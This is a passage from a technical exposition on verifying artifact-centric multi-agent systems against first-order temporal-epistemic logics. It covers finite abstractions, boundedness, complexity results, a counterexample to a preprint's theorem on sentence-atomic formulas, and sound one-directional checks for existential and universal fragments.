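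### The same program over a smaller domain

To verify a program over an infinite domain, we keep all its formulas and replace the domain with a finite one that contains the constants. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that the program over the finite domain generates an abstraction of the original system if the original is b-bounded and the new domain has enough values. By the abstraction theorem, the formula being checked then has the same truth value in both systems. A model checker can build the finite system by trying all parameters and evaluating the program's formulas on finite tables.

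The required size is again 2b + |Con| + max{N, |var(φ)|}. For a program with at most 10 values in each state, 6 constants and at most 5 parameters in a joint action, and a formula with 4 variables, this is 20 + 6 + 5 = 31. A fifth variable would not change the size, a sixth would add one, and raising b from 10 to 11 would add two.

For the order-to-cash program, Belardinelli and colleagues calculate the size for the formula that requires the manufacturer to know that every material order has a matching purchase order. They get 2b + |D₀| + |C_Ω| + 2, where D₀ contains the values in the initial catalogues, C_Ω contains the constants in the actions, and the final 2 is the largest number of parameters in any single agent's action. The theorem requires 6 instead of that 2, because it uses the larger of two numbers, the formula's six variables (id, pc, pr, s, o and s′) and the five parameters that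 the three agents can use together. In the earlier example with 40 values per state, the published sum gives 100 instead of the 104 required by the theorem.

The smaller domain is still large enough because the catalogue values are in every state and need to be counted only once. With d catalogue values, the required size falls to 2b − d + |C_Ω| + 6, which is at most the published sum, 2b + d + |C_Ω| + 2, whenever d is at least 2. A single catalogue row provides two values if its product code and budget are different strings.

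### Testing a given bound, and asking whether one exists

The theorem assumes that the program is b-bounded, which an algorithm can check for a given b. De Giacomo, Lespérance and Patrizi, in *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories*, prove that this check is possible for the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world. They limit the number of rows in each table instead of the number of distinct values, but the idea is the same.

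The method starts from a formula that is true in a state if no possible next action would exceed the bound. Since preconditions and effects are first-order, this can be written as a first-order formula about the current state alone. The method then changes the theory so that actions are possible only where the formula is true. The changed theory is bounded by construction, so the usual procedure can check whether the formula is true in all its reachable states. The two theories behave identically up to the first state from which some action would exceed the bound, so the answer also holds for the original theory.

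For artifact-centric programs, a direct search can also determine whether any run exceeds the bound b. If the initial state has at most b values, then the first state on a run to exceed b comes immediately after a state with at most b values. The action can add only its parameters and constants, so that first state has at most b + N + |Con| values. We change the program so that it stays in the first state that exceeds b. The changed program is then bounded by b + N + |Con|, so we can check over a finite domain whether it ever reaches such a state.

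Deciding whether any bound exists is a different problem. Solomakhin and colleagues report that it is undecidable, and credit the result to *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services*. For artifact-centric programs, we can prove it with the linked-tape encoding of a Turing machine. We add a one-column table, Steps, and have each move of the machine insert a fresh value into it. If the machine halts, the tables stop growing and the system is bounded, but if it runs forever, Steps grows without limit. An algorithm that decided whether a bound exists would therefore decide the halting problem.

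The model checker can still find a bound, if one exists, by testing b = 1, then b = 2, and so on, but the search never ends if the program is unbounded. So a designer who knows that a program is bounded does not need to supply the bound before checking a formula. No computable function gives a limit on how far the search may have to go, because a single test at that limit would then decide whether the program is bounded, which is undecidable.

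The situation calculus has a further difficulty, because a theory may describe its initial state by a sentence that many states satisfy. De Giacomo and colleagues show that no algorithm can always tell whether all of these states are within a given bound. For any first-order sentence ψ, a theory can say that initially either all tables are empty, or ψ is true and a new table has at least one row. All the initial states are then empty if and only if ψ is unsatisfiable, which is undecidable. An artifact-centric program avoids this problem because it starts from a single finite state.

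### Building the bound into the design

A designer can also enforce a bound. Belardinelli and colleagues suggest adding this formula to every postcondition:

∀x₁ … ∀x_{b+1} ( xᵢ = xⱼ for some i ≠ j )

The formula means that no b + 1 values are all different. Quantifiers in a postcondition range over the values of both the old and the new state, so the formula allows at most b distinct values across both states. To limit only the new state, the designer has to restrict the quantifiers to values in the primed tables.

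De Giacomo and colleagues call a similar method "bounding by blocking". In one of their examples, a user can take a photo on a phone only if the result stays within the storage limit, so a user with a full phone has to delete a photo first. They warn that a design needs actions that remove rows, or it can reach a dead end. They also consider theories in which no action adds more rows to a table than it removes, and theories in which facts lapse after a fixed number of steps.

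Some designs are bounded without added restrictions. In another of their examples, a warehouse has k storage locations and a shipping dock. Each location holds at most one item, and a new item can arrive only when the dock is empty. So at most k + 1 items are present at once, although infinitely many can pass through over time.

Blocking changes the system that the model checker verifies. If we limit the order-to-cash program to ten purchase orders at a time, it satisfies the formula that there are never more than ten, but the original program does not. A result about the limited program applies to the running software only if the software enforces the same limit.

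### Business processes written in GSM

In Guard-Stage-Milestone (GSM), IBM's artifact language, an artifact's lifecycle consists of stages, which group activities. A guard is a condition for opening a stage, and a milestone is an objective that closes the stage when achieved. External events, such as a customer's request, supply new data.

GSM can encode a Turing machine, so it is undecidable whether a model can achieve a given milestone. Solomakhin and colleagues translate GSM models into data-centric dynamic systems, a formalism with known decidability results, and prove that the translation preserves behaviour and boundedness. Verification is therefore decidable for GSM models whose states are bounded in size. The result covers a temporal logic in which formulas can refer to a quantified value only as long as it stays in the database.

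Models that never create new artifacts while running are always bounded. Events in such a model can replace the values of existing attributes but cannot add rows, so the amount of data stays constant. This class is small and excludes even a simple order with a list of items, because adding an item counts as creating an artifact and a customer can request items indefinitely before paying.

For other models, Solomakhin and colleagues ask the designer for a maximum number of artifacts that can exist at once, for example ten items per order. The initial state has that many empty containers, each with a flag that shows whether it is free. Creating an artifact fills a free container, or waits until there is one. Deleting an artifact frees its container. The number of containers never changes, but each can hold any number of artifacts, one after another.

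In *Verification of GSM-based Artifact-Centric Systems Through Finite Abstraction*, Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi translate a simplified version of GSM, without data types or timestamps, directly into AC-MAS. GSM has no agents, so they represent the artifacts as the environment and add agents that send it events, one at a time. They call a GSM program *amenable* if the conditions in its guards and milestones are first-order formulas over the artifact tables, and prove that every amenable program generates a uniform system. If the program is also bounded, FO-CTLK model checking is decidable. They assume a bound in their procurement example and leave open how to check it. Solomakhin and colleagues point out that their own modelling strategies could supply a bound.

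### Exponential memory

The number of states in the finite system can be doubly exponential in the length of the input. A table with q columns over m values has m^q possible rows. With 31 values, a four-column table has 923,521 possible rows, and an eight-column table has about 850 billion. Each added column lengthens the description of the program only slightly but multiplies the number of possible rows by m. A table can contain any subset of these rows, so there are 2^(m^q) possible tables.

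Belardinelli and colleagues prove that model checking finite AC-MAS against FO-CTLK is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve using at most 2^p(n) memory, where n is the input length and p is some polynomial. A problem is EXPSPACE-complete if it is in the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The input here consists of the finite domain, the schema, the initial state, first-order formulas for the transitions, and the formula to check.

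Belardinelli and colleagues show that exponential memory is enough by using an algorithm that never stores the whole graph of states. To look for a run to a certain kind of state, for instance, it stores only the current state, a candidate for the next one and a count of the steps so far. A single state takes about m^q bits per table, which is exponential in the input. The count may have to reach the number of states, which is doubly exponential, so it also takes exponentially many bits. The algorithm guesses each next state, but by a standard theorem, removing the guessing at most squares the memory, which leaves it exponential. For nested temporal and epistemic operators, they adapt a known CTL algorithm whose memory grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so it also needs only exponential memory.

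For the other half of the proof, they take any Turing machine that uses at most 2^k tape cells, where k is polynomial in the length of its input, and encode it in a system with one agent. The linked tape needed a separate value to name each cell. Here the name of a cell is its address in binary, spread over k columns:

| Table | Columns | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| P | k + 1 | the address of a non-blank cell and the symbol in it |
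| H | k | the address of the head |
| Q | 1 | the current machine state |
| F | 1 | the accepting machine states |

If k is 3, the row (1, 0, 1, a) in P means that cell 5 contains the symbol a. With 30 address columns, the table can describe a tape of more than a billion cells, although the domain contains only 0, 1, the tape symbols and the machine states.

The agent has a single action without parameters, which performs one step of the machine. A first-order formula describes this step. To move the head, it relates an address to the next one bit by bit, using a subformula of length polynomial in k. The machine accepts its input if and only if the system satisfies EF ∃x ( Q(x) ∧ F(x) ). Model checking is therefore EXPSPACE-hard. The formula to check has only one variable and one temporal operator, so the difficulty comes from the width of the tables.

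### Why the bound for GSM is lower

Solomakhin and colleagues state that verifying a GSM model takes time exponential in the number of artifacts that can exist at once. This is compatible with the EXPSPACE result for FO-CTLK because the two results measure the input differently. Otherwise the difference in complexity would be surprising, since EXPTIME, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, is contained in EXPSPACE, yet the GSM logic is in some ways stronger than FO-CTLK because it builds on the µ-calculus.

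In a GSM model, each artifact is a row with a fixed number of attributes, and the designer limits the number of rows. Ten artifacts with four attributes have 40 entries, and 103 values can fill them in at most 103⁴⁰ ways, or about 10⁸⁰. A limit of ten distinct values without a limit on rows is far weaker, because a four-column table over ten values has 10⁴ possible rows and therefore 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible contents, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. If the number of columns is fixed, the number of possible rows, m^q, is polynomial in m, and the number of states is singly exponential. Checking a µ-calculus formula of fixed size takes time polynomial in the number of states, which is exponential time overall.

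De Giacomo and colleagues explicitly assume a fixed limit on the number of columns in each table, and prove that verifying bounded situation calculus theories is then EXPTIME-complete. For the lower bound, they encode *alternating* Turing machines with polynomial memory. In some states such a machine accepts if at least one next step leads to acceptance, and in others only if all of them do. The µ-calculus can express both conditions in one short formula.

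| Systems | Measure of the input | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finite AC-MAS | length of the description, including the width of the tables, and of the formula | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Bounded situation calculus theories | bound on rows, with the width of the tables fixed | EXPTIME-complete |
| GSM models with containers | number of artifacts that can exist at once | in EXPTIME |
| Bounded, amenable GSM programs | number of states in the finite abstraction, and length of the formula | in PSPACE |

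PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. In the last row, the input already includes every state of the finite system, and there may be exponentially many states or more, so the result is less favourable than it looks beside the other rows.

### Implementations

Belardinelli and colleagues argue that bounds, constants and formulas are usually small in practice, so model checking may be feasible in many cases. They give no running times to support this. They checked the order-to-cash formulas by hand on the finite model, which has far too many states to list, so they must have relied on reasoning about the process. They left building a model checker for future work.

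GSMC, an experimental checker for GSM, already existed. According to Solomakhin and colleagues, it allowed only one artifact of each type, restricted the data types, and checked formulas about the status of stages and milestones without quantifying over data. Belardinelli and colleagues planned to use their abstraction results to improve it. Neither GSM paper reports an experiment.

Once the domain is finite, each "for all" can be replaced by a conjunction over the values in the domain, and each "there exists" by a disjunction. A standard model checker for formulas without quantifiers could then, in principle, check the resulting formula. Over 103 values, the formula that tracks a material order until its purchase order ships would expand to about 114 million atoms, so a practical tool would need to avoid writing them all out.

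Felli, Montali and Winkler (2022), in *Linear-Time Verification of Data-Aware Dynamic Systems with Arithmetic*, use a prototype to show that their method is feasible for a related class of systems. These systems allow linear arithmetic on data, which uniformity rules out. Their method checks properties of single finite runs, whereas FO-CTLK also covers branching time and knowledge.

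## Sentence-atomic formulas, in which no value is carried across time

The decidability results so far restrict the systems. If a system has a known bound and behaves uniformly, a model checker can handle every FO-CTLK formula. For formulas that never carry a value from one state to another, a weaker condition can replace uniformity. This corrects a theorem in the 2013 preprint by Belardinelli and colleagues, which drops uniformity for these formulas and is false as stated.

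### What sentence-atomic formulas can express

*Sentence-atomic FO-CTL*, or SA-FO-CTL, has this grammar:

φ ::= ψ | ¬φ | φ → φ | AX φ | A φ U φ | E φ U φ

Here ψ is any first-order sentence over the schema. The grammar has no clause for ∀x φ and omits the knowledge operators of FO-CTLK. Quantifiers can therefore occur only inside ψ, and their scope is limited to a single state.

In their 2011 paper on deployed systems, Belardinelli and colleagues use the same grammar. One of their examples requires that a product ships only if all the materials for it have already shipped. With the four tables of the order-to-cash scenario, a similar requirement is

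AG ∀id, pc, o ( PO(id, pc, o, shipped) → ∀pr, s ( MO(id, pc, pr, s) → s = shipped ) )

The variable id connects rows of two tables, but both rows belong to the same state. Another of their examples has the form AG EF ψ, where ψ is true if there are no orders of any kind. The formula means that the system can always get back to a state without orders.

Following one order through its lifecycle requires a different kind of formula:

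AG ∀id ( ∃pc, o PO(id, pc, o, paid) → EF ∃pc, o PO(id, pc, o, shipped) )

This means that every order that has been paid for can still ship. The quantifier ∀id is outside EF and its variable is inside, so the formula is not sentence-atomic. No sentence-atomic formula is equivalent to it either, as we can show with two small systems:

| | PO at step 0 | PO from step 1 on |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 | (k7, lamp, 90, paid) | (k7, lamp, 90, shipped) |
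| System 2 | (k7, lamp, 90, paid) | (m3, lamp, 90, shipped) |

The formula is true in system 1 and false in system 2, where k7 never ships. Any sentence-atomic formula that mentions neither k7 nor m3 has the same truth value in both systems, because at each step the two systems are in isomorphic states, which satisfy the same first-order sentences. A formula that mentions k7 can differ in truth value between them, for instance EF ∃pc, o PO(k7, pc, o, shipped). But a formula can mention only finitely many ids, so the same argument works with two ids it does not mention.

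A designer can sometimes get around this limit by changing the system. Suppose we add a one-column table, Watched, which is empty at first. At any time, an agent may copy the id of one current order into it, and after that the table never changes. This sentence-atomic formula then has the same effect as the one above:

AG ( ∃id, pc, o ( Watched(id) ∧ PO(id, pc, o, paid) ) → EF ∃id, pc, o ( Watched(id) ∧ PO(id, pc, o, shipped) ) )

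The table, rather than a variable, now carries the id through time. Since the agent may choose any order and AG covers all runs, the formula covers every order. The extra table adds at most one value to each state.

Sentence-atomic formulas are also easier to check on a finite system. A first-order sentence is either true or false in a given state, so a model checker can evaluate each sentence once per state and label the state with the result. An ordinary CTL algorithm can then use these labels to check the full formula, without replacing quantifiers by long conjunctions.

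### The preprint's theorem and its proof

The theorem concerns a b-bounded AC-MAS P over an infinite domain U, whether uniform or not, and a finite domain U′ that contains the constants and satisfies

|U′| ≥ b + |Con| + N

As before, N is the largest number of parameters that the agents can use together. According to the theorem, every abstraction P′ of P over U′ satisfies the same sentence-atomic formulas as P. Belardinelli and colleagues write the logic's name as SA-FO-CTLK, with a K for knowledge, but the lemma used to prove the theorem covers only temporal operators.

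"Abstraction" has a looser meaning here than in the theorem for uniform systems. P′ has a transition s′ → t′ whenever P has a transition s → t with s ≃ s′ and t ≃ t′. This definition does not use the joined instance, so a value that persists in P may change in P′. If the customer pays for order k7 in P, for example, P′ also has a transition in which a paid order m3 replaces k7. This difference does not affect the truth of sentence-atomic formulas. The sum contains b instead of 2b because the looser definition does not require names for the values in both states of a transition at the same time.

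The definition could also mean that a single renaming has to work for both states, but the proof renames them separately.

The proof first shows that bisimilar systems satisfy the same sentence-atomic formulas. Bisimulation here requires only that related states are isomorphic and can match each other's transitions. Given a run of one system, we can therefore build a run of the other with isomorphic states at every point. Each first-order sentence then has the same truth value at corresponding points, and an induction extends this to the temporal operators. The isomorphism can change at every step because no variable holds a value from an earlier state. This part of the proof is correct, and it implies that the counter and the two-value cycle agree on every sentence-atomic formula without constants, although they disagree on an FO-CTLK formula.

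The remaining step is to show that P and P′ are bisimilar, by relating each state of P to the isomorphic states of P′. Suppose that s ≃ s′ and that P has a transition s → t. Since t has at most b values, U′ has enough names for these values as well as for the constants and the action's parameters. Renaming the values in t gives a state t′ over U′, and P′ has the transition s′ → t′ by definition.

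For the converse, suppose that P′ has a transition s′ → t′, and let s be a state of P that is isomorphic to s′. By definition, P has some transition s″ → t″ with s″ ≃ s′ and t″ ≃ t′. The proof needs such a transition from s, but s″ may differ from s, and no assumption guarantees that s has matching successors. The preprint omits this step, stating only that it "can similarly be shown". The same step occurs later, in the proof for uniform systems, where uniformity provides the missing transition.

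### A system with three states

The gap is more than an omission in the write-up, because there is a counterexample. It is not in the preprint but follows directly from its definitions. The system in the counterexample has a one-column table P and a flag A, which is a table without columns that is either true or false. The values are the natural numbers, and there are no constants. The only agent has a single action without parameters.

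| State | P | A | Only successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ | 0 | false | s₁ |
| s₁ | 1 | false | s₂ |
| s₂ | 2 | true | s₂ |

The system is 1-bounded, so the theorem requires only one value in U′. Let U′ be {0, 1, 2}. The states s₀ and s₁ are isomorphic, because each has one value in P and a false flag. Since s₁ has a transition to s₂, the abstraction also has a transition from s₀ to s₂. The formula EX A is therefore true at the start of the abstraction, but it is false in the original system, because the only successor of s₀ is s₁.

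Enlarging U′ doesn't remove the extra transition, which exists whatever other values are available. The example also works if a single renaming must apply to both states, because replacing 1 with 0 and keeping 2 turns s₁ → s₂ into s₀ → s₂.

Making 0 a constant would separate s₀ from s₁, but a longer run can have the same problem at later states, as with the step counter. If P goes through 0, 1, 2 and 3, and A is true only at 3, then EX EX A is true in the abstraction and false in the original.

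Changing the definition of abstraction would not make the theorem true either, because no finite system agrees with the following 1-bounded counter on all sentence-atomic formulas. The counter starts with the number 0 in P and adds one at each step, and A is true exactly when the number is a perfect square. For each n, the formula with n copies of AX in front of A is true if n is a square, and otherwise the same formula with ¬A is true. If a finite system satisfied all the true ones, A would be true at exactly the square-numbered steps of every run. But every finite system has a run that eventually repeats the same cycle of states forever. On that run A eventually recurs in a fixed pattern, so it cannot match the squares, whose gaps keep growing.

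No algorithm can take a bounded system and a sentence-atomic formula and build a finite system that gives the same answer for that formula. This follows from the undecidability theorem for bounded systems. Belardinelli and Lomuscio state the theorem for FO-CTL as a whole, but their halting formula EF Q(q_h) contains no variables and is therefore sentence-atomic. Such an algorithm would thus reduce the halting problem to checking a finite system.

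### A condition that repairs the theorem

The converse step needs only one more assumption, that if s and s′ are reachable and isomorphic and s → t, then s′ has a successor t′ isomorphic to t.

Under this assumption, P has a transition s″ → t″ with s″ ≃ s′ and t″ ≃ t′. Since s is isomorphic to s″, it has a successor t that is isomorphic to t″ and therefore to t′. P and P′ are then bisimilar and satisfy the same sentence-atomic formulas.

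Every uniform system over an infinite domain meets the condition, because its isomorphic states are bisimilar. Some non-uniform systems also meet it, such as the plain counter, which goes from each number n to n + 1. If there are no constants, all the counter's states are isomorphic and the sum b + |Con| + N is 1. Over a single value, the abstraction is one state with a transition to itself, and it satisfies the same sentence-atomic formulas without constants as the infinite counter.

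Whether the condition holds also depends on the constants that the formula names. If we check EX P(5) on a counter that starts at 0, then 5 has to be a constant. The condition then fails, because the states with 3 and 4 are isomorphic but only the state with 4 leads to 5. The abstraction can go from 0 straight to 5, so the formula is true there but false in the counter. The condition holds again if 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 are also constants.

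The condition guarantees that a finite abstraction exists, but a model checker also has to build it. A program that tests whether one state can follow another is enough to do this for uniform systems, but not here. Consider a system that starts with the constant 0 in P and a flag A set to false. It may stay in this state forever. If a given Turing machine halts after exactly n steps, the system may also move to a state with n in P and A set to true, where it stays. We can test any proposed transition by running the machine for n steps. The condition holds because no two different reachable states are isomorphic. Yet EX A is true if and only if the machine halts.

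If a program can instead produce a complete, finite list of each state's successors, we can build an abstraction for a system that meets the condition:

1. Start with the initial state and list its successors.
2. Keep a successor only if it is not isomorphic to a state already kept. Otherwise, draw the transition to that earlier state.
3. Repeat this for every new state that was kept.

This ends because a bounded system has only finitely many patterns of state. For the plain counter, it ends after one step.

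No general test can determine whether a system meets the condition. For any Turing machine that runs for at least two steps, we can build a system with a step counter and a flag that becomes true, and stays true, once the machine has halted. If the machine never halts, all states are isomorphic and the condition holds. If it halts after n steps, the states with counter values n − 2 and n − 1 are isomorphic, but the flag is true only in the successor of the latter, so the condition fails. A general test would therefore decide the halting problem.

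### The fragment before and after the preprint

The 2011 paper by Belardinelli and colleagues has a similar theorem without this problem. Its systems are uniform because they consist of actions with first-order preconditions and postconditions. The theorem compares runs over the infinite domain with runs over a finite one, excluding states with more than b values from both. The finite domain contains the constants and b + v further values, where v is the largest number of variables in any action. Counting b once is enough because every value in a new state comes from the old state, the action's parameters or the constants.

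The same reasoning applies to artifact-centric programs, with N in place of v. If the order-to-cash program is limited to 40 values per state and has 18 constants, 40 + 18 + 5 = 63 values are enough for every sentence-atomic formula without new constants. The theorem for full FO-CTLK requires 103 values for formulas with up to five variables, and more for formulas with more variables. In a sentence-atomic formula, more variables do not require more values, because the quantifiers range only over the values in one state.

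The preprint extended the 2011 result from systems with first-order actions to those with arbitrary transition functions, where isomorphic states can behave differently. Belardinelli and colleagues wrote that deriving abstractions for concrete programs was what mattered in practice. The theorem is sound for that purpose, since every artifact-centric program generates a uniform system.

The 2014 journal version omits the section on sentence-atomic formulas. In the preprint's abstract, Belardinelli and colleagues announce two restrictions, "one syntactical and one semantical", which they call orthogonal in the conclusion. In the journal version, they announce a single class of systems, those that are bounded and uniform. In the preprint, they promise to prove that any bounded system has a finite abstraction that can be used to verify it, but in the journal version they changed this to require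 that the system be "b-bounded and uniform". They do not explain these changes in the journal version's abstract, introduction or conclusion. The counterexample does not affect the journal version's main theorem, which assumes uniformity.

In 2011, Belardinelli and colleagues left quantification across temporal operators to future work. They expected a major difficulty, because such formulas seemed to require recording values from infinitely many states. The later proof for bounded, uniform systems overcame this difficulty.

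### Formulas that carry one value at a time

A weaker restriction allows at most one free variable in the scope of each temporal or epistemic operator. Formulas that satisfy it are called *monodic*. *Interactions between Knowledge and Time in a First-Order Logic for Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2012) defines them for a logic of knowledge and linear time, but the definition carries over to FO-CTLK. The formula about paid orders is monodic, because only id is free under EF. The earlier specification that follows a material order until its purchase order ships is not monodic, because it carries both an id and a product code across time.

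The well-known decidability results for monodic formulas concern satisfiability, meaning whether some system makes a formula true, rather than model checking. Belardinelli and Lomuscio credit Wolter and Zakharyaschev with introducing the monodic fragment in 2001 and proving satisfiability decidable for various parts of it. Belardinelli and Lomuscio study validity, meaning whether a formula is true in every system of a given class. They give complete sets of axioms for the monodic formulas that are valid in several classes of multi-agent systems, such as those where agents remember everything they have observed.

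Even for satisfiability, the monodic restriction alone does not guarantee decidability. Every first-order sentence without temporal operators is monodic, and no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary first-order sentence is satisfiable. The first-order parts of the formulas must therefore also come from a decidable class.

In model checking, the system is part of the input, so it can encode a Turing machine however simple the formula is. The halting formula EF Q(q_h) has no free variables under its temporal operator, so it is monodic. Model checking monodic formulas is therefore undecidable for bounded systems. It is also undecidable for uniform systems without a bound, because the linked-tape encoding uses the formula EF State(halt), which is also monodic.

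For systems that are both bounded and uniform, model checking is decidable with or without the monodic restriction, but the restriction can make the finite abstraction smaller. A monodic formula carries at most one value at a time from one state to the next, so the proof for these systems works with

2b + |Con| + max{1, N}

values, however many variables the formula has. In the order-to-cash program limited to 40 values per state, a single finite system over 103 values is therefore enough for all monodic formulas without new constants.

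## Existential and universal formulas: checks that are sound in one direction

Limiting how many values a formula carries across time does not make model checking decidable for unbounded or non-uniform systems. Another restriction lets a formula's operators refer only to some run, or only to all runs. Model checking stays undecidable, but this restriction allows checks whose positive answers are reliable.

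If we remove states and transitions from a system, every run that remains is also a run of the original, so an existential formula that is true in the smaller system is true in the original. If we add behaviour, every original run remains, so a universal formula that is true in the larger system is true in the original. Negative answers do not carry over, because the smaller system may lack the run that makes an existential formula true, and the larger one may contain a run that violates a universal formula but does not exist in the original.

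### Searching among small states

In their preprint, Belardinelli and colleagues define the existential fragment, FO-ECTLK, by this grammar:

φ ::= ψ | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ∀x φ | ∃x φ | EX φ | E φ U φ | K̄ᵢ φ | C̄ φ

Here ψ is any first-order formula, so negation can apply only to formulas about a single state. K̄ᵢ φ abbreviates ¬Kᵢ ¬φ and means that φ is true in some reachable state that agent i cannot distinguish from the current one. C̄ φ means that φ is true in some state at the end of a chain of reachable states that starts at the current one, where some agent cannot distinguish each state from the next.

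The *b-restriction* P_b of a system P keeps the reachable states with at most b distinct values and all transitions between them. The number b must be at least the number of constants and initial values taken together. Belardinelli and colleagues prove that every FO-ECTLK formula true in P_b is also true in P.

The proof is by induction on the formula. A state has the same tables in both systems, so first-order formulas have the same truth value in both, and quantifiers range over the same active domain. Any run that makes EX φ or E φ U φ′ true in P_b is also a run of P, and any state in P_b that an agent cannot distinguish from the current one is also in P.

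The theorem fails for formulas about all runs. For example, the formula "no reachable state has more than b distinct values" is true in P_b by construction, but false in P if P is unbounded.

Belardinelli and colleagues use the theorem for an incremental search. A model checker starts with a value of b and checks the formula on P_b. If the formula is true in P_b, it is also true in P. If it is false in P_b, the model checker raises b and tries again. Belardinelli and colleagues compare this search to bounded model checking, an established method that limits the length of runs instead of the size of states.

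An example is the formula that some run of the order-to-cash program, with eight status words and ten catalogue values, reaches a state with 25 distinct values. The search starts at b = 18, finds no such state up to b = 24, and finds one at b = 25, where the customer can have fourteen open orders at once. The 25 values are the fourteen order ids, the ten catalogue values and the word "prepared".

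P_b can still have infinitely many states, so each round needs a finite abstraction. If P is uniform, P_b is too, because renaming does not change how many values a state contains. The theorem for bounded, uniform systems then applies. In the last round of the example, a domain of 93 values (2 · 25 + 18 + 25) is enough. If P is not uniform, even a single round may be impossible to compute, since model checking bounded systems is undecidable in general.

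The search can also find design errors. The negation of "no run reaches a bad state" is an existential formula, so if the search finds a bad state in P_b, the original property is false for the whole system.

### What the search finds and what it misses

Suppose EF ψ is true in P for some first-order sentence ψ. Then a finite path leads from the initial state to a state where ψ is true. If no state on this path contains more than b values, P_b contains the whole path. The search therefore finds a witness for EF ψ whenever there is one.

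The same argument covers every formula in the grammar. EX φ needs one suitable successor, E φ U φ′ needs a finite path, and K̄ᵢ φ needs one indistinguishable state and a path that reaches it. C̄ φ needs finitely many such states. The formula ∀x φ needs a witness for each value of x, but x ranges over a finite active domain. A true formula therefore has a witness made of finitely many states, and some b is large enough for all of them.

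Belardinelli and colleagues call the procedure "sound but clearly not complete". For this grammar, it can fail only by running forever on a false formula. For example, in the linked-tape encoding of a machine that never halts, EF State(halt) is false in P_b for every b, so the procedure never stops. No procedure can avoid this in every case, because the fragment is undecidable even over uniform systems. A negative answer is final only if P has no states beyond the limit, which makes P_b and P the same system. For artifact-centric programs, an algorithm can test whether this holds for any given b.

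The grammar has no operator EG, where EG φ means that φ is true at every point of some run. If we add EG, the theorem remains true, but the search can miss a witness. For example, suppose a system has a one-column table, Log, that starts with one value and gains a fresh one at every step. The formula EG ∃x Log(x) is true, but its only witnesses are infinite runs whose states keep growing. P_b allows only b − 1 steps before the table is full, so no value of b is large enough for the search to find a witness.

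This cannot happen if the agents can always skip, because the system can then stay in its current state forever. EG φ is therefore true whenever φ is, and the search for EG φ succeeds as soon as the search for φ does.

### Two gaps in the definition of the restriction

The definition of P_b keeps every small state that P can reach, even if all paths to it go through states with more than b values. Such a state doesn't affect EX and EU, because no run of P_b from the initial state reaches it. But K̄ᵢ refers to all reachable states, so it can depend on such a state.

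Suppose we add to the linked-tape encoding a second agent whose only table is always empty, so that it cannot tell any two states apart. Suppose also that when the machine halts, the first agent empties all its tables except State. The resulting state contains only the value "halt", so if P can reach it, the definition keeps it for every permitted b. The formula K̄₂ State(halt) is therefore true in P_b if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can complete even one round of the search.

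We can repair the definition by keeping only the states that the system can reach without exceeding b on the way. The theorem still holds because P_b only gets smaller. The search still finds every witness because b already had to be large enough for the paths as well.

The second gap concerns states with no successor. The semantics defines EX and EU in terms of infinite runs. In the Log system, every path in P_b ends when the table is full, so P_b has no infinite runs. EF φ is therefore false in P_b for every φ, and the search never confirms that Log can contain two different values, although this happens after one step.

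One repair is to require only a successor for EX and a finite path for EU. This changes nothing in the original system, because every finite path there extends to an infinite run. The arguments above about what the search finds assume this reading.

Another repair is to let the agents skip in every state, as Belardinelli and colleagues suggest for P. Each small state then has itself as a successor in both P and P_b.

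Adding a loop only where P_b has a dead end would be wrong. With b = 2, the Log system would then satisfy the formula that some run reaches a state with exactly two values and still has exactly two at the next step, which no run of the original system does.

In the 2014 journal version, Belardinelli and colleagues no longer define FO-ECTLK alongside FO-CTLK. They still propose skip actions to guarantee successors, which closes the second gap but not the first.

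### Universal formulas and counterparts

For universal formulas, we need a system with more behaviour than the original, and it should be finite. Belardinelli and Lomuscio construct one for bounded systems that need not be uniform. Their universal fragment, FO-ACTL, has this grammar:

φ ::= P(t₁, …, t_q) | ¬P(t₁, …, t_q) | φ ∧ φ | φ ∨ φ | ∀x φ | ∃x φ | AX φ | A φ U φ

The examples also use AG, which the grammar omits, so we add it here. The fragment has no equality, because the construction can merge different values into one.

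Merging all isomorphic states and keeping every transition between them can add transitions that the original system lacks, as in the counterexample for sentence-atomic formulas. These extra transitions are harmless for universal formulas. But merging also discards the information about which value is which, and this is a problem when a formula carries a value from one state to the next.

Belardinelli and Lomuscio solve this with *counterpart semantics*, an approach from modal logic in which no individual has to exist in more than one state. Each state has its own set of individuals, and a counterpart relation links the individuals of one state to those of the next. Each individual has at least one counterpart and may have several. AX φ is true of an individual if φ is true of all its counterparts in all successor states. An ordinary database system is the special case in which each value's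 only counterpart is itself.

One such model *simulates* another if it can match every state, transition and counterpart of the other. Matching two states requires a map from the individuals of the first onto those of the second. The map must preserve the constants, and a row must be in a table exactly when its image is in the corresponding table. Several individuals can have the same image, so an infinite domain can be mapped onto a finite one.

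Belardinelli and Lomuscio prove that if a universal formula is true in a model that simulates the original model, then it is true in the original. In the case of AX φ, if the formula is false in the original, then φ is false of some counterpart in some successor state. The simulating model has a matching successor and a matching counterpart. By the induction hypothesis, φ is false there as well, so AX φ is false in the simulating model.

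### A counterexample that the counter does not have

Belardinelli and Lomuscio illustrate the method with the counter that adds one to the number in P at each step. Its states are all isomorphic, so the abstraction has a single state with a transition to itself. That state has two individuals:

| Individual | What it represents | Counterparts in the next state |
|---|---|---|
| a | the number in P | b |
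| b | every other number | a and b |

The individual a is not its own counterpart, because no number stays in P for two steps. The individual b has two counterparts, because one number outside P enters P at the next step and the others stay outside.

Now consider two formulas:

1. AG ∀x ( P(x) → AX ¬P(x) )
2. AG ∀x ( P(x) → AX AG ¬P(x) )

The first formula means that no number is in P at two consecutive steps. It is true in the abstraction because the only counterpart of a is b, which is not in P. This check involves only one state and two individuals, but it proves that the formula is also true in the counter, which is infinite and non-uniform.

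The second formula means that no number ever returns to P. It is false in the abstraction, where a has the counterpart b and b has the counterpart a. But this counterexample is spurious, because no number in the counter returns to P after leaving it. Suppose P contains 5. At the next step P contains 6, and b represents both 5 and 7. One step later, P contains 7. The abstract counterexample combines 5 leaving P in the first step with 7 entering P in the second, as if they were the same number.

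The second formula is true in the counter, but the abstraction does not show this. Searching for a violation does not help either, because none exists and the search never ends.

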